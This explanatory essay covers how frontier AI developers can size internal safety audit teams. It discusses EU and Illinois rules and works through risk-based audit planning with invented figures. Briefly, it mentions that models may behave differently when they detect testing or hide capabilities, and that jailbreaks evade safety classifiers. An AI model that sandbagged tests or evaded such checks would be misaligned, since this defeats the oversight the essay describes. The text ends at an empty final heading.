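# How AI developers can decide the size of their internal safety assurance and audit teams

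## What is being sized, and who requires it

Frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, run a growing set of safety measures. They test models for dangerous capabilities, filter harmful requests, restrict who can copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and set conditions that a model must meet before release. Safety assurance means checking, with evidence, that such measures exist, are well designed and work. An internal audit team does this checking inside the company, independently of the managers it checks, and reports to the board of directors on risk management and controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal audit to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. An AI developer that wants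 such a team must decide how many people, how much money and how much outside help the work needs.

Companies usually decide the size of an assurance or audit team by planning from a risk map, which records the company's risks, how they could come about and which controls are meant to prevent them, or by comparing themselves with their peers. Either way, they first have to know which jobs belong to the team and what outsiders require of it.

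### The three lines

The usual division of labour comes from the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) applies to AI companies. The first line builds and runs the product and is responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, the first line includes the team that builds filters against requests for help with biological weapons. The second line supports the first but also monitors and challenges it. For example, a risk team might oversee the capability thresholds at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back a release.

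Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in either job. An auditor might test whether the filters block what their builders claim, and whether the risk team would notice and act if a model crossed a threshold.

### Where the boundary runs

The size of the team depends on which of these jobs count. People often group safety researchers, security staff, evaluators and auditors together under the word "safety", including in published headcounts. The term "internal audit" is also ambiguous. In much of the AI literature, as Schuett notes, it means any audit that a company's own staff carry out, while in corporate governance it means a specific function with a fixed purpose and a direct line to the board. Researchers who attack their own company's model to find its weaknesses are doing an internal audit only in the first sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),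 which rates the safety policies of AI companies, has separate criteria for an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board risk committee.

Evaluators are the hardest group to classify. According to Schuett, the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Some developers have a separate team that runs further evaluations before release, using prompts that the development team has not seen. This separate team does safety assurance, but tests that the development team runs on its own work are better counted as development.

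A fictitious developer illustrates how much the counts can differ. It has 3,000 employees, $20 billion in annual revenue and 30 areas that an auditor could examine. It rates 10 of these areas as high risk, 12 as moderate and 8 as low. The staff numbers below are also invented.

| Group at the invented developer | People (invented) | Line | Safety assurance? | Internal audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
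| Researchers and engineers who build safeguards | 150 | First | No | No |
| Security staff who run access controls | 90 | First | No | No |
| Evaluators separate from the model teams | 40 | Second | Yes | No |
| Risk team that oversees thresholds | 20 | Second | Yes | No |
| Internal auditors | Undecided | Third | Yes | Yes |

This company could truthfully report 300 safety staff, 60 people in safety assurance, or no internal audit at all. A board that hears only the first figure may well conclude that the safety work is being checked adequately. The company still has to decide how large the internal audit team in the last row should be and what outside help it needs, which depends partly on the 60 people in the second line. Under the IIA's 2024 standards, which Schuett cites, the head of audit must coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on their work. If the evaluators'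 work is sound, the auditors can check a sample of it and spend their time elsewhere.

What auditors examine matters as much as who they are. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model (whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour), of the surrounding systems (whether access controls, logging and incident response work) and of governance (who can approve a release, and who can override a refusal). They rate model audits as the most expensive because these need scarce specialists and secure access to the models, and because the results go out of date as attackers find new ways around safeguards. They rate governance audits as the cheapest because auditors can use established methods. They base this ranking on reasoning about skills and access and give no cost figures, but it is plausible. Auditors with conventional training could cover much of the governance level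 but little of the model level, however many of them there are.

### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett's argument starts with the board, whose non-executive members work part-time and depend on the executives for information. The executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are. The head of audit, or chief audit executive, reports how far the board can trust that account, which might, for instance, rely on a flawed method of estimating risk.

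Much of the benefit of auditors would come from finding weak practices that nobody else has a reason to look for. A developer may never have tested for some capability. Laboratory results may reveal little about how a model behaves in real use, and a model might at some point behave well only because it is being tested. The safety frameworks that Schuett examined contained commitments to pause if safeguards proved inadequate, and the people involved have a strong motive to find the safeguards adequate because a pause is extremely costly. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a company follows its framework in substance or only completes the formalities.

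Schuett also suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, though he grants that this is not a typical role for auditors. Because internal audit is independent of management but part of the company, an engineer could raise a concern without taking dangerous information outside. The dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board in 2023 illustrates how much a gap in the board's knowledge can matter. The directors who dismissed him had reportedly felt that he was withholding important information from them. Schuett thinks it is difficult to tell whether an internal audit team would have changed anything.

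Schuett's evidence is indirect. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. He had no AI developers to study because, based on public information, none seemed to have an internal audit function. That observation predates the rules described below and is a poor guide to whether developers have one in late 2026.

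Schuett concedes several limits that bear on the size of the team, including that audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. He considers such a delay worthwhile, but every audit also takes time from the people being audited, and a budget that covers only the auditors omits that time.

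Management can also capture the audit team by influencing it informally, even if the team is officially independent. Hiring more auditors does little to prevent this. Schuett proposes complementing internal auditors with outsiders such as external auditors, independent red teams (groups that attack a system to expose its weaknesses) and ethics boards.

The last limit is ability, because the value of internal audit depends mainly on whether auditors can recognise ineffective practices and are willing to report them. Few candidates know both AI and auditing. Schuett recommends a mix of auditors whom the company trains in AI and AI governance specialists whom it trains in audit. Headcount is therefore a weak measure of what a team can do, and a small team that can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one may add more than a much larger team that cannot.

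### What the rules require

The European Union imposes the most detailed duty. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which range from major accidents to loss of control over an AI system. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet that requirement ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards, which are more formal, give them a legal presumption of conformity.

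Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. Signatories must allocate four tasks:

- oversight, which typically goes to a committee of the board;
- ownership of the risks, which goes to the executives who run research or products;
- support and monitoring, which goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those businesses;
- assurance to the board that the company's risk processes are adequate.

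Apart from oversight, these tasks correspond closely to the three lines. As a model for assurance, the Code describes a responsible person, such as a head of internal audit, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and by external assurance as appropriate. Smaller companies can meet the requirement by having the board itself carry out periodic assessments. Gomez and colleagues interpret the Code as letting developers decide how to source and structure the function.

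Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee an allocation of resources that is "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Commitment 8 doesn't specify a headcount, a share of the budget or a ratio of auditors to employees, but it names four kinds of resource: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The last two matter in practice because an audit team with enough staff but no computing power to rerun an evaluation has to take the result on trust.

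Official guidance has since concentrated on who should do what. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026 by DG CNECT, the European Commission department responsible for digital policy, interprets Commitment 8 and adds a detailed checklist for allocating tasks. It covers resources in less depth, on the ground that task allocation most needs clarification. The legal principles it applies include proportionality, which fits a standard that varies with the risk.

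The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates the requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq, 2026) dates them to 29 August and lists their safety topics as model safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer may therefore have to justify its arrangements to a regulator without an official figure to measure them against.

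Illinois instead requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) and assess their internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have comparable laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

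These provisions govern the auditor's competence and independence but don't specify how many auditors are needed. The outside audit also doesn't replace an internal one. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the outside audit tests whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. An internal auditor can examine any risk that the board cares about, at any time of year. The outside audit will probably also create internal work, since someone has to assemble the evidence, arrange access and follow up on the findings.

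The third instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable, so it could not compel a company to maintain a team of any given size.

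### Resources follow the plan

The rules don't specify a team size, so a developer can start from the audit profession's principle. Under the standards quoted in The IIA's *Budgeting the Internal Audit Function* (2018), the head of audit must ensure that resources are "appropriate, sufficient, and effectively deployed to achieve the approved plan". The board and its audit committee approve the level of resources, and the head of audit has to tell them if it falls short. The IIA adds that there is no simple formula for the budget.

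Under this principle, the company decides what to audit, works out how much labour that takes, and only then sets the headcount. Its weakness is that a board can make almost any team sufficient by approving a smaller plan. Suppose the invented developer employs just enough auditors to examine its 10 high-risk areas every year. The team is sufficient if the plan covers only those areas, but too small if the board asks for all 30, even though the company's risks are the same in both cases.

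The EU Code is stricter on this point, at least on paper, because it ties resources to the risks of the models themselves. A signatory's team could be large enough for its approved plan but still too small under the Code if the plan leaves out a serious risk.

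## From a map of risks to a year's audit work

If the size of the team is to depend on the risks of the models, planning has to start with a record of those risks. Auditors call this risk-based planning. They put the most effort where residual risk, the risk that remains after existing controls, is highest. A company could instead audit every area in rotation, or do only the audits that the law requires. Gomez and colleagues accept that rotation and legal requirements may also influence the priorities in a risk-based plan.

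The procedure produces a number of audit days (one audit day is one auditor's working day spent on an audit). The developer first lists its risks, traces how each could lead to harm, and identifies the controls meant to prevent that harm. It then turns those controls into units that an auditor can examine, rates the risk in each unit, and decides how often to audit it and for how long. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025) sets out the general method, and Gomez and colleagues adapt it to AI with examples.

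### From risks to auditable units

The core of the risk map is the risk register, or list of risks. Gomez and colleagues present a register with five entries as an illustration. They give 15 points each to a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model, theft of the model's weights by a state, and assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A test that misses a dangerous capability gets 10 points, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company gets 8. They don't define the scale, and three entries have no date of last assessment.

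The missed capability is a failed control as well as a risk. It is one way the cyberattack could happen, so a developer that lists both risks has to take care not to plan the same audit twice.

A company's risk team usually keeps the register. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises the head of audit to rely on another team's risk assessment only after the auditors have validated it and found the company's risk management effective. At the invented developer, the auditors would therefore have to examine the 20-person risk team's work before using its ratings.

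Tracing a risk means writing down the steps between a hazard and the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques the attacker would use, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It also advises them to identify the stages at which help from an AI model would be necessary or a significant advantage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps step-by-step pathways for six risks, including cyber offence and the loss of control over AI systems. A developer could use published pathways as a first draft but would have to add its own controls.

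Suppose an outsider wants to use a released model to attack a hospital network. The developer's tests may have missed the model's hacking skills, or the people who approved the release may have given the risk too little weight. The attacker still has to get past the safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful requests or answers. After that, the attack succeeds only if monitoring fails to detect the misuse or the response team fails to stop it. Gomez and colleagues identify a control at each of these points and treat each one as an auditable unit, something an auditor can examine on its own.

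| What goes wrong | Auditable unit | Level | What the audit would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the capability | Tests for dangerous cyber capabilities | Model | Whether the tests identify such capabilities before release |
| The release goes ahead anyway | Governance of release decisions | Governance | Whether decisions give cyber risks proper weight |
| Harmful output reaches the attacker | Safety classifier | Model | Whether it blocks harmful output when someone tries to evade it |
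| Nobody notices the misuse | Monitoring after release | System | Whether it detects patterns of misuse in real use |
| The misuse continues | Incident response | System | Whether the company can contain and remedy confirmed misuse |

This one risk produces five auditable units, but five risks would produce fewer than 25, because many controls guard against several risks. Incident response, for example, would also matter if someone stole the weights. Once the developer has traced each risk to its units and removed the duplicates, it has a full list of auditable units, called an audit universe.

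The Institute of Internal Auditors says there is no single way to build this list. Units can be processes, systems, projects, legal entities or outside suppliers that the company has the right to audit. The Institute wants each unit to have clearly defined objectives, scope and resources, and mentions that some companies check the list against the organisation chart for gaps.

The number of units is of little use for sizing a team without an estimate of how long each one takes to audit. The invented developer has 30 units, but it could have divided each in two and had 60, with about the same amount of audit work.

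### Rating the risk that remains

The developer now has to rank its units. In one worked example from the Institute of Internal Auditors, auditors score the likelihood and impact of eight risks for each unit, each from 1 to 5, and add up the 16 scores. A total of up to 32 is low risk, 33 to 45 is moderate, 46 to 59 is high and anything above that is extreme. The auditors then judge whether the unit's controls are adequate, need improvement or are inadequate. They rate a moderate-risk unit's residual risk as low if its controls are adequate and moderate if they are inadequate.

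An AI developer should adapt this scoring before using it. Adding the scores gives a very unlikely catastrophe (1 for likelihood, 5 for impact) a total of 6, the same as a middling risk that scores 3 on both. Multiplying them would rank the catastrophe below the middling risk, at 5 against 9. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls the example simplified and says impact should generally weigh more than likelihood. The financial scale would also need changing, because its top band starts at $25 million, about 0.1% of the invented developer's $20 billion in revenue.

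The example also gives a unit with a good reputation credit for its controls twice. The criteria for likelihood already take account of whether controls work, and the auditors then lower the rating again if the controls are adequate. In a company that has never had internal auditors, that reputation may rest on what the managers of the controls believe about them. It would be safer to give little credit for a control until someone independent has tested it. Gomez and colleagues use similar reasoning in their sample plan, where they justify an audit of incident response partly by noting that the capability is untested.

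Before finalizing the plan, the head of audit also needs an assurance map, a table showing who already checks each risk. The map shows gaps and duplication, such as a planned audit that would repeat the evaluators' own tests. When auditors rely on work done by others, the head of audit is still responsible for the conclusion and, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors, should periodically reconsider whether to keep relying on that work.

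### How often to audit each unit

Companies usually audit riskier units more often. For example, the Institute of Internal Auditors suggests auditing high-risk units at least annually, or once every 12 to 18 months. It suggests every 19 to 24 months for moderate-risk units and every 25 to 36 months for low-risk units, though a company might not audit low-risk units at all. Gomez and colleagues give slightly different ranges of 12 to 24 months for moderate risk and 24 to 36 months for low risk. The differences matter little because the profession doesn't prescribe fixed intervals.

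Residual risk alone is a poor guide to how often an AI developer should audit, since findings about models go out of date much faster than findings about systems or governance. A classifier that worked in March can fail in April, even if the company has changed nothing, because somebody has found a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Access controls and logging mostly change when the company decides to change them, so auditors can find out and respond. The right to approve or block a release changes even less often.

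Developers also replace the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases occur roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three between annual audits. Even an accurate test result can lose its meaning as the world changes. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that today's advanced cyber capabilities may later become common defensive practice.

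Some of the risk also arises and passes before the public knows that a model exists. Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. Two auditors would need ten weeks to complete an audit of 100 person-days, so they could easily finish after the period they wanted to examine. Auditing the standing controls on internal use may be more practical than auditing each new model, especially since Gomez and colleagues doubt that model audits are feasible while a developer is rapidly changing the model before release.

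Governance findings stay valid longer, but they can still mislead. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known vulnerabilities. Rapid growth can also change reporting lines before the next annual audit. Anthropic, for instance, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

Developers can choose among several audit frequencies. Gomez and colleagues compare the trade-offs but give no monetary figures. Annual audits are the professional baseline. They are predictable and sustainable for the audited teams, but their findings may be out of date for months before the next audit. They best suit governance and more stable systems.

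Quarterly audits shorten that gap, but a unit that takes 100 days to audit would take 400 days a year if every audit were a full one. The audited teams also have to provide interviews, documents and demonstrations four times a year and fix whatever the auditors find, which takes time away from safety and engineering work. Audits this frequent are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries. Gomez and colleagues recommend them selectively, for instance after a safety incident, after an unexpected gain in capability or when a risk threshold is crossed.

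An ad hoc review examines one urgent question outside the audit plan and takes six to eight weeks under existing methods for rapid reviews. It gives more limited assurance than a full audit, takes auditors away from scheduled work, and makes short-notice demands on teams that may already be handling an incident. A developer that expects such reviews has to reserve time for them. The Institute of Internal Auditors notes that heads of audit often reserve a percentage of the plan for later requests.

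In continuous auditing, software collects evidence and tests controls automatically. This could spare the audited teams many repeated requests, but most of the cost comes at the start. Engineers have to build and maintain the monitoring, audit teams often lack the skills to use it, and the company has to protect a large store of sensitive data and have someone check the audit software. Continuous auditing suits logging and access controls better than questions of judgement, such as whether a test for dangerous capabilities was demanding enough.

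Updating the plan takes much less staff time than carrying out more audits, and the work falls mainly to the head of audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and describes quarterly or rolling updates for companies whose risks change quickly. Gomez and colleagues consider periodic updates during the year the minimum for frontier developers, citing Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks that used its models. In August 2025 the company described humans as closely involved in directing such attacks. By November it had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An annual plan that treated cyber misuse as a moderate risk in the summer could have been wrong by the autumn.

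### Estimating the days

The last step is to estimate how long each audit will take. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests considering the nature and complexity of the audit, the resources that comparable audits have used and the date of the last one. A developer setting up its first team has no comparable audits of its own, so its first estimates are little more than guesses.

Gomez and colleagues provide a sample plan with three audits:

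- 100 days in the first quarter for the tests of dangerous cyber capabilities;
- 100 days in the second quarter for the safety classifier;
- 80 days in the third quarter for incident response.

The paper doesn't explain how it derived these numbers, and it describes its examples as illustrative rather than complete or factually accurate. It came out of a programme in which, according to Ulster University, small teams produce policy research over 12 weeks. The figures are useful as a common starting point, but they aren't evidence of how long such audits take.

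The days cover planning, fieldwork and reporting. During fieldwork, auditors test whether each control is well designed and works in practice. For the classifier, Gomez and colleagues would want access to its architecture and training data, results of attempts to evade it, its performance in real use and records of past evasions. Their sample finding, on incident response, is that the company had deleted important conversation data under its normal retention rules before investigators could use it, which an auditor who only read the incident policy would probably have missed.

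### The invented developer's year

For a first calculation, the invented developer's head of audit assumes that an audit takes 100 days for a high-risk unit, 80 for a moderate-risk unit and 40 for a low-risk unit. The 100 and 80 come from the sample plan, although the plan's 80-day audit was for a unit with high residual risk. The 40 is only an assumption. She audits high-risk units every year, moderate-risk units every two years and low-risk units every three. All the figures in the table are invented.

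| Residual risk | Units | Days per audit | Interval | Average days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 100 | 1 year | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 12 | 80 | 2 years | 480 |
| Low | 8 | 40 | 3 years | 107 |
| **Total** | **30** | | | **1,587** |
| Three extra audits a year for four high-risk units | | 100 | | 1,200 |
| **Total with quarterly audits** | | | | **2,787** |

Auditing four units quarterly raises the total by about 76%. Those four units then take 1,600 days, more than the whole annual plan required before the change. Choosing which units need quarterly audits therefore affects the budget far more than decisions about the eight low-risk units, since ending all audits of those would save only 107 days a year.

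The extra 1,200 days are close to a worst case because they include time for a full audit from scratch every quarter. A repeat audit could focus on what has changed, such as new jailbreaks or a new model version. If each repeat took 40 days (another invented figure), the increase would be 480 days rather than 1,200. Shorter repeats make sense only if the first audit was thorough and the control's design hasn't changed much since.

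The total is also an average over several years. A new team has no earlier findings to rely on, and under this schedule some moderate-risk units would wait two years for their first audit. Auditing every unit once in the first year would take 2,280 days, even without quarterly audits. A developer could accept the wait for most units, but the risk ratings that justify it would be untested.

Small choices about intervals change the result considerably. If the head of audit used the longest of the Institute of Internal Auditors' example intervals and left out the low-risk units, she would need about 1,147 days a year. With annual audits of high-risk units and the shortest example intervals for the rest, she would need about 1,760. Both plans would follow the same guidance and use the same risk ratings and audit lengths. A board that sees only the total can't tell which choices produced it, so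 the intervals should appear next to it.

The total also depends on the risk ratings. Moving one unit from moderate to high risk adds 60 days a year, because its audits become longer and more frequent. This gives managers who want fewer audits a reason to argue for lower ratings, and a head of audit who wants a larger team a reason to argue for higher ones. Errors in the underlying risk map would also affect the total.

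The calculation also simplifies by tying the length of an audit to the unit's risk. Reviewing who can approve a release may take far less than 100 days even if the risk is high, since most of the evidence is documents and interviews. An audit of capability tests may take much more. The total leaves out the work of building continuous monitoring and any reserve for ad hoc reviews.

### Are 100 days realistic?

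Comparisons with other sectors give only weak support for the assumed days. eCampusOntario's *Developing a Multi-year, Risk-based Internal Audit Plan for a Retail Chain* includes a schedule that it describes as typical. In that schedule, a large audit, such as one of cybersecurity management, takes 825 hours, a medium one 550 and a small one 330, or about 103, 69 and 41 eight-hour days. If the invented developer used these figures for its high-, moderate- and low-risk units, its annual total would be about 1,554 days, 2% below the original calculation.

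The close match offers limited reassurance, because the retail chain is a fictitious company in a teaching exercise, and its hours were chosen as reasonable figures for students to work with. A retailer's auditors also don't have to judge whether a model is hiding a capability or rerun tests on an unreleased system. The comparison is more convincing for reviews of access controls or incident response, where auditors can use established methods from IT and cybersecurity.

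Other published durations are in weeks or months rather than audit days. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which have a precedent at the Global Fund, a financier of health programmes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of outside audit for AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors would typically spend a few weeks on one AI system, with access to several versions of the model and limited non-public information. At the next level, they would spend months on one or more systems and on broader company practices, with deeper access to the models, extensive internal documents and staff interviews.

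The labour these durations involve depends on the size of the team. Three auditors working for two months would use about 120 audit days, while one auditor working for three weeks would use 15. An assumption of 100 days is therefore compatible with a small team examining one unit fairly thoroughly. It would probably be too low if the auditors had to design and run their own tests of a model. The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are proposals rather than records of completed work.

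If high-risk audits took 150 days instead of the assumed 100, the invented developer's annual plan would grow by 500 days, and the plan with quarterly audits would grow by 1,100. None of the published figures comes from the logged hours of a finished audit at an AI company, so the developer's own first audits would be its best source. It could start by auditing one model-level unit, one system-level unit and one governance unit, record the days each takes, and revise the other estimates before it asks the board for a permanent budget.

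## From audit days to staff, contractors and tools

The hypothetical developer's plan takes 1,587 audit days a year at the ordinary intervals, and 2,787 if the auditors return to four high-risk units every quarter. To turn those totals into a headcount, the head of audit has to estimate how many days a year one auditor can spend on audits. Plausible deductions from the 260 weekdays in a year leave about 137 days.

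### How many audit days one person provides

The Institute of Internal Auditors gives an example that starts with 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours) and deducts time for activities outside the audit plan. It lists these activities but leaves each company to decide the size of most deductions, so the amounts below are invented.

| Deduction | Hours deducted (invented) | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
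| None | | 2,080 |
| Holidays and leave | 240 | 1,840 |
| Training | 80 | 1,760 |
| Meetings | 160 | 1,600 |
| Quality checks on the audit team's own work | 80 | 1,520 |
| Vacant posts (10% of what is left) | 152 | 1,368 |
| Follow-up and urgent requests (20% of what is left) | 274 | 1,094 |

The remaining 1,094 hours equal about 137 eight-hour days. The annual plan's 1,587 audit days therefore require 11.6 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time employee for a year), or about 12 auditors. The plan with quarterly audits requires just over 20. Dividing 1,587 by 260 weekdays would give only about six auditors for the annual plan, roughly half the number needed.

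The number of auditors needed depends on the deductions. If follow-up and urgent requests took 10% of the remaining time, the annual plan would need just over 10 auditors, and at 30% it would need just over 13. A developer can therefore easily make a small team look sufficient by reserving less time for this work. With a 20% reserve, twelve auditors have about 410 days a year for it. An urgent review that occupies two people for six to eight weeks would use 60 to 80 of those days, so the reserve covers at most five or six such reviews, and fewer because auditors also use it to follow up earlier findings.

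A new team has less capacity than this because everyone is a new hire in the first year, and the Institute of Internal Auditors also deducts time for new hires who aren't yet fully productive. If the invented developer's auditors managed three-quarters of their normal output, each would provide about 103 days. Auditing all 30 units once in that year takes 2,280 days, of which 12 new auditors could supply about 1,230. Contractors would have to do the other 1,050 days of work, or the company would have to postpone it until the second year. Hiring permanent staff to do it would leave the company with too many auditors once the backlog was gone.

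These numbers don't include the head of audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors reports that heads of audit often estimate that management and supervision take 80% of their total time. The other 20% is 416 hours a year, and at the invented developer, leave and training alone take 320 of those. It is safer to assume she does no audit days. Including her, the team is 13 people for the annual plan and 21 or 22 with quarterly audits.

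### What an assurance map takes off the total

Both totals are based on the auditors doing all the checking themselves. An assurance map shows where they can do less. The extract below covers five of the invented developer's ten high-risk units, and its entries are also invented.

| Auditable unit | Who already checks it | Can the auditors rely on that work? | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
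| Safety classifier | Evaluators, who attack it every quarter | Largely, after repeating a sample of the attacks | 100 | 40 |
| Access to model weights | An outside firm, for a security certificate | Partly, because the certificate doesn't address theft by a state | 100 | 60 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Evaluators, who run the tests | No, because the tests are their own work | 100 | 100 |
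| Release decisions | The risk team, which takes part in them | No, for the same reason | 100 | 100 |
| Incident response | Nobody | There is nothing to rely on | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | | | **500** | **400** |

Saving 100 days reduces the annual plan to 1,487 days, which requires about 11 auditors instead of 12. That is a small reduction for a company with 60 people in its second line, but a cautious head of audit would probably start with one of about that size. The Institute of Internal Auditors expects other teams to provide sufficient coverage of some high-risk areas in mature and highly regulated organisations, but a frontier developer with a new audit team is not yet that kind of organisation.

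Before relying on another team's work, the auditors should establish that the team has no responsibility for what it checks, has the skills to check it, and was trying to answer the same question as the auditors. The work must also be recent, with records good enough for an auditor to repeat part of it. For example, a classifier test from six months ago may meet every condition except being recent.

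The evaluators appear twice in the table with opposite results because they designed the capability tests but didn't build the classifier. Their attacks on the classifier are therefore independent evidence, but an auditor who accepts their test results as proof that the tests work has counted the same evidence twice. Suppose the tests miss one dangerous capability in ten. Auditors who ran their own tests and caught half of the misses would cut the miss rate to one in twenty. If they only read the evaluators' reports, the rate would stay at one in ten, but the board would receive two favourable reports and feel safer than before.

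Existing checks also cover some areas much more than others. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance at frontier developers consisted mostly of tests of particular model capabilities and safeguards, along with security certificates. They saw little evidence of outside checks on governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. An assurance map would therefore save a typical developer audit days mostly on model tests and security, and few on governance, where an internal team may be the only one checking.

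### Skills as well as hours

Twelve auditors trained in finance and IT would have enough hours for the annual plan but not the expertise to carry it out. An auditor reviewing a test for dangerous capabilities has to judge whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the testers got the best performance out of the model, and whether the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Generalists can check that the testers followed their written procedure, but they can't tell whether that procedure would reveal a dangerous capability.

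The Institute of Internal Auditors advises heads of audit to keep a list of their team's skills and compare it with the skills that the planned audits need. The head of audit then has to calculate capacity separately for each scarce skill. Suppose four of the invented developer's high-risk units are at the model level. Auditing each once a year takes 400 days, which needs about three specialists, and the remaining 1,187 days need about nine generalists.

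Quarterly audits change the split sharply. Findings about models go out of date fastest, so the four units audited every quarter would probably be these same four. Auditing them would then take 1,600 days, or about 12 specialists, while the need for generalists would stay at nine. Even if generalists did half of the work on those audits, such as interviews, records and reporting, the company would need six specialists instead of three, and about six more generalists. The specialists would be harder to recruit.

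A company can also train its own auditors, rotate staff through the audit team, or borrow an expert from another department, whom the Institute of Internal Auditors calls a guest auditor. A borrowed evaluator would have the right skills from the start. But she shouldn't audit tests she helped design, and a company with only 40 evaluators may struggle to find one who had no part in designing them. She may also be reluctant to criticise a manager she will soon work for again.

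### In-house, co-sourced or outsourced

A company that lacks the necessary skills has to buy them. It can keep a fully in-house team, outsource all the work, or use co-sourcing, in which an internal team owns the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for parts of it. Gomez and colleagues judge that in-house and co-sourced teams expose less sensitive information, while a fully outsourced team raises fewer doubts about independence. The entries on cost and expertise below are based on how each arrangement works, since no AI developer has published comparable figures.

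| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Salaries, whether or not there is enough work | Salaries for steady work, fees for the rest | Fees for every day, including time spent learning the company |
| Expertise | Knows the company well but may lack specialists | Combines both, if insiders can judge the specialists' work | Wide choice of specialists, who know the company less well |
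| Independence | Auditors depend on the company for their careers | Outsiders add a separate view, but the company chooses them | Greatest distance from managers, though the provider wants to keep the contract |
| Information security | Fewest people with access | Company can limit outsiders to what each audit needs | Most outsiders with broad access |

Dividing an employee's annual cost by the number of weekdays understates what she costs per day of useful work, which makes contractors look more expensive by comparison. Suppose a specialist costs $600,000 a year, or about $2,300 for each of 260 weekdays. After leave, training, meetings and quality work, she has 190 days for audits, follow-up and urgent requests, so each of those days costs nearly $3,200. A contractor at $3,000 a day would be slightly cheaper, but only before counting the weeks the company paid him to learn its systems.

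Information security restricts the choice more at a frontier developer than at most companies, because a useful audit of a model may require access to unreleased versions, training data or the tests themselves. Gomez and colleagues consider co-sourcing well suited to tiered access, in which the head of audit decides who sees what. Outside testers also need to keep their questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The staff expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

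Co-sourcing looks like the best fit for the invented developer. It could employ nine generalists and two specialists, and buy additional specialist days from contractors. The two specialists would provide about 274 of the 400 specialist days needed, and contractors would provide the other 126. The permanent specialists would also be needed to judge the contractors' work. Without them, the head of audit would be signing conclusions that nobody on her team could check.

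### OpenAI's embedded assessors

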